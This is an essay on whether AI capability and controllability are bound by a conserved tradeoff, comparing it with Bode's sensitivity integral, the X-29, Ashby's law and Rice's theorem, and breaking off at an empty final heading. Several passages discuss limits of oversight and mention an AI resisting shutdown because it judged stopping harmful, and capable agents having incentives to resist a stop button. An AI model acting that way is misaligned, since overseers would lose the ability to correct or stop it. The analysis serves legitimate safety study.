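# Is There a Conserved Tradeoff Between AI Capability and Controllability?

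## The question and what would count as an answer

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems want them to be both capable and controllable. Capability is what a system can do, as measured by a stated test. Controllability is how reliably the people responsible for the system can direct, correct and stop it. The two often conflict in practice. For example, an agent that waits for a person's approval before every step is easier to stop than one that runs unattended, but it is also slower. This is a tradeoff, meaning that with the methods available, getting more of one good requires accepting less of another.

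Researchers disagree about whether the tradeoff between AI capability and controllability is permanent. Control engineers have proved that some feedback systems have a permanent tradeoff, called the waterbed effect. In these systems, lower sensitivity to disturbance at some frequencies forces higher sensitivity at others, because a total called the Bode integral cannot change. The tradeoff between capability and controllability might be similar. It would then be conserved, meaning that a quantity no design can change would determine the tradeoff, and a gain in one place would force a loss in another.

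A good deal of money and policy depends on the answer. If the tradeoff is conserved, safety researchers can choose where the risk goes but cannot lower the total, and anyone who wants more control has to accept less capability; if it is not, research can reduce the risk itself. Companies are making promises that presuppose some answer. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports on a 37-page draft that puts human control at the centre of Microsoft's model development from 2027 onwards. If the tradeoff is conserved, a company that keeps such a promise is at a permanent disadvantage to rivals that make none. Otherwise, the disadvantage lasts only until better methods replace the ones that cause it.

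### Capability, controllability and their neighbours

Capability is easier to define than controllability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A model with a calculator and plenty of computing time may solve problems that it can't solve without them, so a capability score is always specific to the test that produced it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) ties capability to a stated evaluation protocol for this reason, and also to avoid the word "intelligence", which has no agreed definition.

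Control is harder to define. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing on loss of control never establishes what control is. They define it broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, humanity could stay in control of what it cares about without controlling any AI system directly, so it is too broad for a question about the systems themselves. Two of their observations still apply, that control comes in degrees and that it is relative to whoever holds it. The second is why the definition above refers to "the people responsible". A model that responds readily to its builder's instructions may respond just as readily to an attacker's, and only the builder's control counts as controllability here.

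Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, offer a narrower and more practical definition. They call a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it keeps its ordinary usefulness when nobody is sending it a control signal. This is a sensible design goal, but the usefulness requirement causes trouble here. A system whose controls reduced its everyday performance would not count as controllable, so part of the tradeoff would disappear by definition. It is better to leave usefulness out of the definition and measure any loss of it separately. Li and colleagues themselves expect drawbacks, such as unnecessary human intervention and safeguards that block harmless actions.

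Controllability differs from alignment, which concerns whether a system has the right aims. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. They argue that this is sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough safety measures might control even an unaligned system. Whether it is sufficient depends on what the developers intend. A system with admirable values could still resist shutdown because it judged that stopping would do harm, and that would be a failure of developer alignment only if its developers had intended it to accept correction. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists not undermining human oversight separately from acting on good values.

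Controllability is also different from safety, which Bengio and colleagues define as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. A model too weak to hurt anyone is safe even if it follows orders badly. The two can even conflict. Uuk and colleagues relay an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that a system that follows direct orders literally can be dangerous, because people phrase orders badly or ask for harmful things. If developers give the system more latitude to interpret orders, that danger falls, but so does their control over what it does next. A study that counts harmful outputs therefore measures safety, and it may provide little evidence about whether anyone could have stopped the system.

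### How developers shape a model

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language. Development begins with pretraining, the stage that uses the most computing power, in which the model learns patterns from its data. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on additional data, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they do not want. Safety training uses both techniques and commonly produces refusals, in which the model declines a request. Developers want the model to refuse to help with a weapon, but refusing a harmless chemistry question is a loss of performance.

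Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. A common way to measure how much safety training reduces a model's general capability is to subtract its general benchmark score after the training from its score before. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" this way.

Benchmarks measure capability better than they measure control. Navaie (2026) writes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that capability research has to show what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do. For a safety claim, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Similarly, a model that obeys the stop order in every test may still ignore it under untested conditions, so any controllability score is less reliable than the corresponding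 capability score.

### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of the tradeoff tend to switch between three claims of very different strength, one about dials, one about frontiers and one about conservation.

The dial claim is that a given method has a setting that trades performance for control, such as how often an agent must wait for approval. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems aligned while they improve themselves, contains several such settings. Stricter constraints or earlier stopping reduce drift away from alignment but also reduce improvement in quality. The paper measures this tradeoff as quality gained per unit of drift. If the dial claim is right, changing the setting should raise the method's score on either control or performance and lower its score on the other. Hardly anyone disputes that such dials exist, but we can't infer from one method's dial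 what another method could achieve.

The frontier claim covers every method available at a given date. A frontier is the set of best available combinations of two goods, here capability and controllability, where neither can rise unless the other falls. For any design inside the frontier, some other design does at least as well on both and better on one. If the claim is true, the best systems at any one date will show a tradeoff, and better methods will push the whole frontier outwards over time.

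Different methods trace different curves. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. At six points in each training run, the researchers plotted how far they had suppressed one value, the pursuit of power, against the side effects across the system as a whole. Each method had its own frontier in a separate region of the plot. The axes were not capability and control, so the result shows how frontiers can differ by method but doesn't answer the main question. *Safety Instincts* (2025) is more directly relevant. It reports that models trained with its method resisted, on average, more than 98% of jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's safeguards)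 while their benchmark scores held steady or rose, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered scores. On those tests and against those attacks, the new method combined safety and capability in a way that no setting of the older method had.

The conservation claim is far stronger. It holds that no method, including those nobody has invented yet, can exceed a certain total. Every apparent gain should then come with a matching loss that a careful enough search would find. One genuine counterexample would refute the claim, but repeated failures to find one would not establish it, because they would also occur if the right method had not been invented yet. Support has to come from a proof and from evidence that real AI systems meet the proof's assumptions. The claim also has to specify where the losses can occur, because otherwise no experiment could count against it.

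### A toy example

Suppose a laboratory tests three designs and scores each out of 100 for capability and control. Design A gets 90 and 60, B gets 80 and 70, and C gets 70 and 80. Each pair sums to 150, so a design that scores ten points higher on control scores ten points lower on capability. This pattern would suggest a conservation law but not establish one.

Then a new method produces design D, which scores 88 for capability and 75 for control. These sum to 163, so the total was never conserved. A and C stay on the frontier because D is slightly less capable than A and slightly less controllable than C, but B drops off because D beats it on both. There is still a tradeoff, since choosing among A, C and D means trading capability against control, and D may well have a dial of its own.

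Another problem, which doesn't depend on D, is that the step from 60 to 70 on the control test may not be as large as the step from 70 to 80. The scale is a convention, and another laboratory might reasonably have squared the control scores and divided by 100, which would keep them between 0 and 100 and leave every design in the same order.

| Design | Capability | Control | Sum | Control, squared and divided by 100 | Sum on the new scale |
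|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 150 | 36 | 126 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 150 | 49 | 129 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 150 | 64 | 134 |
| D | 88 | 75 | 163 | 56.25 | 144.25 |

On the new scale, A, B and C no longer have equal sums, although the designs have not changed. A laboratory that had started with this scale would never have suspected a law. Conversely, for any set of designs in which more control always goes with less capability, someone can construct a control scale that makes the sums equal. A constant total found after the fact is therefore no evidence of conservation. "Conserved" means something only if capability and control share a unit, and if there is a reason for choosing that unit other than making the sums match.

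D's advantage over B is more robust because it holds under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. Any total that rises with both capability and control must be higher for D than for B. A defender of conservation can only reply that D has some other drawback, such as the computing time it uses or a risk that the control test missed. That is a fair reply, but the defender must then include that drawback in the total, in the same unit as the rest.

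The literature has not found such a unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as one quantity minus the other, but notes that neither has an agreed single-number measure, so the subtraction illustrates the problem but can't be calculated. Theorists can stipulate a unit. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a model in which the square of the alignment measure trades one-for-one against interpretability, the degree to which people can understand a system's workings. Without the square, the rate would vary along the curve, as it does in the table.

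### The main positions

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes the boldest claim of a hard limit. It proposes that capability and control are a "conjugate pair", like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, so that gaining more of one means giving up some of the other. Some who expect a limit argue that an overseer who knows less than the system, or can compute less, cannot check everything it does. Others argue from incentives that a system good at pursuing goals will usually have reason to avoid being stopped. The opposing view is that any capability lost to control reflects immature methods, and that research can shrink the loss, perhaps to almost nothing.

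Hoscilowicz prefers measurement to argument from principle, and contrasts two hypotheses. One is that a system can be far more capable than people and still easy to steer, and the other is that control collapses as capability grows. A collapse would be alarming, but it would not show that the tradeoff is conserved. Controllability could fall with each generation of models because control methods were improving more slowly than the models, and in that case the remedy would be to improve the methods faster.

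## The waterbed effect in control engineering

The waterbed effect follows from a theorem about feedback. A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares that with what its operator wants, and acts on the difference. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, whether it is an amplifier, an aircraft or a reactor. Khammash (2016) recounts in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* that telephone amplifiers in the 1920s drifted so badly that somebody had to readjust them every hour. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Labs found that he could steady an amplifier by feeding part of its output back into its input with the sign reversed, although this reduced the amplification.

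### Loop gain and sensitivity

The loop gain, L, is the factor by which a signal's size changes in one trip around the feedback loop, through the controller and the plant. Suppose a disturbance would move the output by an amount d without correction. The loop subtracts L times the actual output y, so y = d − Ly, which rearranges to y = d/(1 + L). The factor 1/(1 + L) is the sensitivity function, S. Without feedback, L is 0 and S is 1, so the disturbance passes through unchanged. With L = 9, a tenth of it remains.

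L depends on how fast the disturbance varies. If it were a large positive number for every disturbance, there would be no tradeoff. Engineers treat a disturbance as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. At each frequency ω (in radians per second, where one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s), the loop changes both the size and the timing of the wave, so L is a complex number. Plants take time to respond, and a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. If L = −0.5 at some frequency, then S = 2, and the feedback doubles the disturbance.

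### Bode's theorem

In 1945 Hendrik Bode published a result that limits how far any controller can avoid this. For a large class of loops,

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from 0 to infinity.

Here |S(iω)| is the size of the sensitivity at frequency ω, and i is the square root of −1. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it enlarges them. Halving the disturbance over one band of frequencies exactly offsets doubling it over another band of the same width. On a plot of ln|S| against frequency, the area below the zero line equals the area above it, which is why engineers call this the waterbed effect.

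The theorem applies only if the loop is linear, meaning that twice the input produces twice the output, and its properties do not change over time. The system must also be stable once the feedback is connected, and L itself must be stable and have at least two more poles than zeros.

For a typical linear loop, L is a ratio of two polynomials in a variable s. The poles are the values of s that make the denominator zero, and each describes a motion that the system makes on its own. With a pole at −2, a small displacement decays like e^(−2t), while with a pole at +2 it grows like e^(2t) and the system is unstable. The zeros are the values of s that make the numerator zero, and they describe motions that do not show up in the output. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) gives an example. A person who balances a stick while looking at certain points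 on it may see the stick as stationary although it is swinging, and the zero gives the frequency of that unseen swing.

With two more poles than zeros, L falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. Most physical plants meet this condition, because heavy or slow components cannot follow rapid shaking.

### Why the total is fixed

Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give a proof that needs little more than the positions of the poles. Write L as N/D, where N and D are polynomials. Then S = D/(D + N). The roots of D are the open-loop poles, which describe the system before anyone connects the feedback, and the roots of D + N are the closed-loop poles, which describe it afterwards. So ln|S| splits into separate terms, one for each pole, and each pole's contribution has a standard integral. If feedback moves a single stable pole from −a to −b,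 for example, the integral changes by (π/2)(a − b). Adding up the contributions for a stable L gives

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = (π/2) × (sum of closed-loop poles − sum of open-loop poles).

A more negative pole means the system returns to rest faster. Feedback can therefore reduce sensitivity on balance only if it makes the system faster on balance, which is how Emami-Naeini and de Roover interpret the formula.

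The last step uses school algebra. In a polynomial that begins with sⁿ, the coefficient of sⁿ⁻¹ is minus the sum of the roots. If L has at least two more poles than zeros, the highest power in N is sⁿ⁻² or lower, so adding N to D does not change that coefficient. The controller can therefore move individual poles but cannot change their sum. This makes the two sums in the formula equal, so the integral is zero regardless of the controller's design.

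### A worked example

For example, the loop L = k/(s + 1)², where k is the strength of the feedback, has two poles at −1 and no zeros, so it meets the conditions. Feedback moves the poles to −1 ± i√k, which still add up to −2.

For a very slow disturbance, S = 1/(1 + k). Feedback reduces disturbances at frequencies below √((k + 2)/2) and amplifies those at higher frequencies. The amplification peaks at ½√(k + 4), at frequency √(k + 3).

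| Feedback strength k | Slow disturbances shrink to | Amplification starts at (rad/s) | Worst amplification | Area below the zero line, and above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1/9 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 2.8 |
| 24 | 1/25 | 3.61 | 2.65 | 6.1 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 7.11 | 5.07 | 14.7 |

Raising k from 8 to 24 cuts slow disturbances from a ninth of their original size to a twenty-fifth, but it also raises the worst amplification from about 1.73 to about 2.65.

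That tradeoff may be well worth making. The theorem conserves an area, but it doesn't imply that disturbances in every part of the area matter equally. If nearly all the real disturbances are slower than 2 rad/s, strong feedback helps the operator of this loop a great deal and does little harm. Khammash likewise argues that good design in general puts the fragility where disturbances seldom occur. Large practical improvements are therefore possible even with a conserved total, provided the designer knows which disturbances to expect.

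### Unstable plants

The total is worse than zero when L is unstable. The size of a pole's contribution to |S| depends on its distance from the imaginary axis and not on which side it lies, so an unstable pole at +p contributes to ln|S| exactly as a stable pole at −p would. Replacing +p by −p in the sum of open-loop poles lowers that sum by 2p, and the formula above then gives πp where it previously gave zero. With several unstable poles,

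∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles).

The area of amplification must now exceed the area of reduction. The faster the plant runs away when left alone, the larger the excess.

A limit on the worst amplification follows in two lines. Let the plant have one unstable pole, p, and let W be the usable bandwidth, the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as its designer intended. Above W the loop does almost nothing, so S is close to 1 and ln|S| is close to 0. The whole area πp must then fit between 0 and W. If the largest value of |S| is M, the area is at most W ln M, and so

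M ≥ exp(πp/W).

No controller can achieve a lower peak with that plant and bandwidth. A controller reaches the limit only if it amplifies every disturbance below W by the same factor, so any controller that reduces some of them has a higher peak.

This limit rises steeply with p, which is why nobody can balance a pencil the way almost anyone can balance a broom. For a stick of length ℓ with its mass at the far end, p is √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. A person's usable bandwidth is roughly 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12 rad/s, the worst amplification is at least 2.1 for a stick 1.2 metres long, 4.5 for one of 30 centimetres and 20 for one of 7.5 centimetres. Each stick is a quarter as long as the one before, which doubles p and squares the limit.

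### Stein's dirt and the X-29

The stick calculation comes from Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, who thought his profession had neglected Bode's result. He gave the first Hendrik W. Bode Lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, in December 1989 (Stein, 1989), and a magazine later printed the text (Stein, 2003). Stein observed that the integral is a conservation law, like those for energy and momentum, but that nobody had named the conserved quantity, so he proposed "dirt", because engineers would rather not have it. He compared a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one frequency to another but can't get rid of it, so every ditch leaves a mound somewhere else. He worried that engineers who let modern software do the digging no longer checked where the dirt went.

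His main example was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable on purpose. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the lift, which wastes some of the lift and adds weight, and they wanted to avoid this at supersonic speeds. But the centre of lift moves forward when an aircraft slows down, so a slight instability at supersonic speed became a severe one at subsonic speed. In some conditions the unstable pole reached 6 rad/s, so a small uncorrected error in pitch would have doubled about every 0.12 seconds. According to NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015), several technical experts wrote letters advising against flying the aircraft.

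Stein estimated the usable bandwidth from the limits of the hardware. The sensors were good to about 120 rad/s, the airflow was predictable to about 100, and the control-surface actuators worked to about 70. The computers passed signals faithfully up to 30 or 40 rad/s, and the fuselage began to bend at about 40. He took 40 rad/s as the limit, for which the formula gives a worst amplification of at least exp(6π/40), or 1.60.

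A pilot also needs the controller to reduce slow disturbances, which raises the peak further. Stein assumed that sensitivity would rise in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s and stay flat from there to 40. The integral then gives a peak of exp((6π + 3)/40), about 1.73; Stein put it at roughly 1.75. Military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees, the extra timing shift a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. A peak of 1.75 guarantees only about 33 degrees, and a realistic version of Stein's loop achieved 35. Several design teams had argued for years about who was making a mistake, and none found an acceptable controller. The X-29 flew with a special exemption from the rules and completed 374 test flights without incident before it retired in 1992. Stein's rule of thumb from the episode was that usable bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. At exactly ten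 times, the peak can be no lower than 1.37.

NASA's later study, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025), used detailed models of the X-29 and confirmed Stein's figure of 40 rad/s but not his reasons for it. The fuselage began to bend only at about 70 rad/s, and the computers were fast enough. The limit came mainly from an interaction between the actuators and the control law, so the usable bandwidth depended partly on the controller's design, whereas Stein had treated it as a property of the hardware.

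One of Grauer's calculations shows that the lower bound on the worst amplification can change while the Bode integral stays fixed. He took a version of the X-29 loop with an unstable pole p of 3.05 rad/s and built it up in stages. With the basic controller and actuators, the effective bandwidth W was about 25 rad/s. Adding the sensor and filters cut it to about 16, and adding a compensator that made corrections arrive earlier raised it to about 40. At every stage the integral of ln|S| was 9.5872, which is π times the pole, as Bode's theorem requires. But the lower bound on the worst amplification, exp(πp/W), fell from 1.82 at the lowest bandwidth to 1.27 at the highest, because the compensator spread the same area over a wider range of frequencies.

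Grauer also found that the real aircraft was less robust than Stein had estimated. At a pole of 5.12 rad/s, the model of the main control system had a peak of 2.7. The integral correctly showed that the X-29 would be hard to control, but Grauer judged this kind of estimate too imprecise for design work, where engineers still need detailed models and simulations.

The linear theorem also leaves out limits on how far and how fast real actuators can move, which make matters worse. When an actuator's speed is limited, the controller has, in effect, less bandwidth for large movements than for small ones. Stein used this to explain the crash of a prototype of the Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter, in February 1989. He interpreted the 1986 Chernobyl accident similarly. The reactor was unstable at low power, with a pole between 1.5 and 2 rad/s, which should have been manageable. But the operators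 had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off automatic shutdown circuits, and when the power began to rise, the remaining rods went in too slowly to stop it.

### Exceptions

The theorem does not cover every feedback loop, and some of the exceptions are less useful than they look. The simplest exception is a loop with only one more pole than zeros. Emami-Naeini and de Roover work through the example L = (s + 1)/s². Its open-loop poles are both at 0, while its closed-loop poles add up to −1, so the integral is −π/2. Reduction therefore outweighs amplification, and disturbances are amplified by a factor of at most about 1.15. The loop L = k/(s + 1) does even better because it reduces disturbances at every frequency.

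Engineers can rarely exploit this, because real hardware adds poles. Suppose the actuator in the loop (s + 1)/s² has a slight lag, which multiplies L by 1/(εs + 1), where ε is small and positive. The loop now has two more poles than zeros, so the integral is exactly zero however small ε is. The lag adds the missing area of π/2 as slight amplification at high frequencies. A model that leaves out a fast component can therefore appear exempt from the theorem when the real loop is not.

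Digital controllers, which act at fixed time steps, have no such exception for stable loops. In a companion paper on these controllers, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) give an example with one more pole than zeros in which the two areas cancel exactly.

A designer could also try to avoid the tradeoff by spreading the amplification thinly, but this requires bandwidth. The theorem fixes the area above the line but not its height, and the range of frequencies is infinite, so in principle a designer could keep the worst amplification as close to 1 as desired. For the worked loop at k = 24, the area is about 6.1. Holding the worst amplification to 5 per cent while keeping the same reduction would mean spreading that area over at least 124 rad/s, although the useful reduction ends at 3.6 rad/s. Stein pointed out that the loop would have to follow its design very precisely throughout this range,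 and no physical system does so beyond a certain frequency. Digital controllers cannot spread the amplification without limit, because their time step sets a highest frequency.

Some plants prevent amplification from being spread over high frequencies, even in theory. A zero with a positive real part makes a plant respond in the wrong direction at first, as a reversing car does when the driver turns the wheel. For these plants, Emami-Naeini and de Roover cite a version of the integral that gives progressively less weight to higher frequencies, so amplification at very high frequencies hardly counts towards the balance.

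Advance information is a more substantial exception. An ordinary feedback controller detects a disturbance only through its effects, so it always acts late. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) considers a controller that also receives a preview of the disturbance. The disturbance takes time to reach the plant, and a remote sensor sends the preview through a channel that carries at most C bits per time step. For Gaussian (bell-curve) disturbances, the new bound is Bode's total minus C, where the total is now the base-2 logarithm of S averaged over frequencies.

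Without the channel, the average for a stable plant was zero. With a channel of one bit per time step, it can fall as low as −1, which is enough to halve the disturbance at every frequency without amplifying it at any. Martins and colleagues constructed a case that reaches this bound. With unlimited capacity, the controller could cancel the disturbance completely. The average is therefore fixed only for a given amount of information. The timing of the information also matters, and *The effect of delayed side information on fundamental limitations of disturbance attenuation* (Zhao, Gupta and Cortes, 2015) derives a separate bound for information that arrives late.

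A shortage of information has the opposite effect. *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (Martins and Dahleh, 2011) considers a controller that receives its measurements through a channel with limited capacity. Stabilising an unstable plant uses part of that capacity, leaving only the remainder for reducing disturbances. This restriction applies in addition to Bode's.

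Using a nonlinear controller does not generally avoid these limits, even though Bode's original theorem assumes linearity. The preview bound holds for nonlinear and time-varying controllers, as long as the plant is linear. In *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Fang and Zhu (2020) proved related limits for any controller that keeps the plant stable and does not use information from the future, including controllers that learn. They showed that the average size of the error signal has a minimum that depends on the plant's unstable poles and on how unpredictable the disturbance is, given its past. These general results are inequalities, so they lack the exact balance of areas in Bode's linear theorem, and a controller can perform worse than the limit without gaining anything elsewhere.

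### Conservation of robustness in biology

Living cells use feedback heavily, and Khammash argues that the same tradeoff applies to them. His main example is a mathematical model of how a tissue renews itself. When a stem cell divides, each daughter either remains a stem cell or becomes a mature cell, which eventually dies. The more mature cells there are, the less likely a daughter is to remain a stem cell, and this feedback keeps the population steady. The disturbance is a fluctuation in the death rate of mature cells, caused by injury or disease, for example.

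Strengthening the feedback in this model protects the population better against slow fluctuations but amplifies medium-speed ones. The area of reduction approximately equals the area of amplification at any feedback strength, which Khammash calls "conservation of robustness". He also cites an experiment that exposed yeast to osmotic stress (the kind salt causes) that rose and fell at various rates. Growth suffered severely at one rate. This confirms that a cell's feedback can leave it fragile at some frequencies, but it doesn't show that total robustness is conserved.

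Khammash then changes the structure of the model. In the original version a daughter cell has only two possible fates, so making one less likely makes the other more likely. A sudden rise in renewal therefore reduces the supply of mature cells before increasing it, and this initial response in the wrong direction limits what any feedback can achieve. If daughter cells have a third option, such as becoming dormant or turning into another type of cell, feedback can make both original fates less likely at once. The new model still has a tradeoff between slow and medium fluctuations, but it has much more robustness to distribute and lower peak amplification.

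Khammash applies the same reasoning to the X-29. No controller could have removed its airframe's limit, but a conventional airframe with backward-swept wings would have had a less severe limit or none of the excess that instability adds. Similarly, simple models of how cells break down sugar are badly fragile when they include only one of the two known feedback paths, and adding the other removes most of the fragility. In both cases, the total is conserved across controllers but depends on the plant.

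## The case for a hard limit from information and computation

Bode's theorem covers feedback loops around machines such as amplifiers and aircraft. The best arguments that control must fall short as AI systems become more general come from two broader bodies of theory, one about information and the other about computation. The first argument is that an overseer can respond only to differences they can detect. The second is that no procedure can check every program that a general-purpose system might write or run.

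### Requisite variety

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. His law of requisite variety relates the disturbances that can strike a system, the responses available to a regulator, and the outcomes that follow. The variety of a set is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different things in it, so a set of eight has a variety of 3 bits. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, write the law as

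variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Suppose that eight disturbances are equally likely, that the regulator has two responses, and that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when they get the same response. The regulator must then give the same response to at least four disturbances, which lead to at least four different outcomes. The disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the responses can remove at most 1 bit, so at least 2 bits of variety remain in the outcome. The regulator would need eight responses to hold the outcome to a single value.

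Girolami and colleagues also give a version in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and takes account of how likely each possibility is. Write D for the disturbance, R for the response and O for the outcome. Then

H(O) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)],

where H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who already knows the disturbance. The bracket is the mutual information between response and disturbance, or how far the response depends on what happened. A regulator that chose between its two responses by tossing a coin would have H(R) = 1, but H(R|D) would also be 1, so the bracket would be zero and all 3 bits would remain.

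When the law is applied to AI, the overseer is the regulator and the system's possible behaviours are the disturbances. A person who can only approve or reject an agent's proposals supplies at most one bit of information per proposal, no matter how many kinds of proposal the agent might make. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, adds that a regulator with a good strategy and enough power to act can still be limited by information, because corrective signals may not arrive fast enough. A more general system has a wider range of behaviours, but the people watching it read and think no faster. On this argument, the share of its behaviour that they can correct must shrink.

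The argument relies heavily on the assumption that one response cannot deal with many disturbances. According to *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), Ashby's law depends largely on this way of counting disturbances, and real applications are valid only where it holds. The assumption often fails. A driver can brake for a child, a dog or a fallen tree, and the car stops in each case. Likewise, an overseer who switches off an agent gets much the same outcome whatever the agent was about to do.

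Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove a more general inequality that allows for such responses. With feedback, a controller can remove at most as much uncertainty as the best single action removes without observing the system, plus one bit for each bit of information the controller gathers. In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can only flip the state or leave it alone. Neither action removes any uncertainty by itself, so the controller has to observe the state. If both states are equally likely, a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. If the controller had an action that sent both states to 0, it could remove the whole bit without a sensor.

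Shutting a system down is like sending both states to 0. An overseer needs little information to stop a system, but a great deal to correct its work in detail while it runs. Requisite variety therefore doesn't rule out a simple overseer with a reliable stop button, although a capable agent may have incentives to resist the button. It does limit how finely that overseer can direct the system without losing some of what the system can do. This is a tradeoff between control and capability, and it gets worse as the system's range of behaviour widens.

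### The link to the Bode integral

Information theory connects Ashby's law to the Bode integral. The entropy rate of a signal that arrives one step at a time is the new uncertainty per step, given everything before it. When a Gaussian disturbance passes through a linear digital loop, its entropy rate changes by the average of log₂|S| over frequency, which is the total that Bode's theorem fixes. If that total is zero, feedback leaves the entropy rate unchanged. *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* (Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang, 2022) reviews several studies that make this connection. Martins and colleagues prove more generally that, without advance information, no controller, linear or otherwise, can bring the entropy rate of the error below that of the disturbance.

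Ashby's law suggests why. Without a preview, the controller's response carries no information about the unpredictable part of the next disturbance, so the bracketed term in Ashby's inequality is zero. A preview channel can raise that term by at most the channel's capacity, and it can lower Bode's total by at most the same amount.

Unlike Bode's linear theorem, which is an equality, Ashby's law only sets a lower bound on the uncertainty that remains after regulation. A regulator that learns one more bit about the disturbance may be able to remove one more bit of uncertainty without making anything worse elsewhere, so the law gives no reason to expect a conserved total. If requisite variety is the right model of oversight, control becomes harder when systems diversify faster than overseers learn about them, and easier when overseers learn faster.

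### Yampolskiy's argument

*On Controllability of AI* places the burden of proof on those who think highly capable machines can be controlled. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they invest in solving it, but Yampolskiy found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that this one is solvable. He defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that handled it would also handle the easier ones.

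He concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for AI that is 100 per cent safe. He thinks this is not good enough because a single failure could end humanity, making partial safety worthless. He divides the proposed remedies into those that limit what a system can do, such as restricted environments and off switches, and those that shape its goals. He considers the first group temporary measures at best.

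The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled doesn't show that it can't be. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a claim of impossibility covers every mind that anyone could design. Much of the conclusion also follows from demanding perfection, which no bridge or aircraft achieves either. If control comes in degrees, a proof that it is never complete doesn't show how close to complete it can get.

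Yampolskiy grants that some programs are fully controllable. For example, a program that plays noughts and crosses is controllable because a person can verify its source code. He therefore needs a reason why verification would fail somewhere between that program and a general intelligence, and computability theory offers one.

### Rice's theorem

A checker can go through every position in noughts and crosses, because there are only a few thousand, but it can't go through every case for a program that may run for any length of time on any input. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a procedure D could. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and runs D to determine whether that program stops when given its own code. G then does the opposite, running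 forever if D's output is yes and stopping if it is no. When G is given its own code, D's output about G is therefore wrong.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result from whether a program stops to almost everything else it does. His theorem covers properties of a program's behaviour, not its text. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, a checker can easily tell whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, but no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever reveal a password.

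A perfect detector of harmful programs would solve Turing's halting problem. Given any program, one can write a second that runs the first and then does something harmful, so the second is harmful exactly when the first stops. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) credits this step to Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that nobody can contain a superintelligence with certainty.

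Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work for all programs, but a developer needs to check only the one it has built. Similarly, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, but it is easy to show that x² = 2 has none. Engineers do prove useful facts about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with the proof in mind. The theorem matters more when an AI system writes new programs as part of its work, because the overseer can no longer choose which programs to check.

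### A gatekeeper for programs

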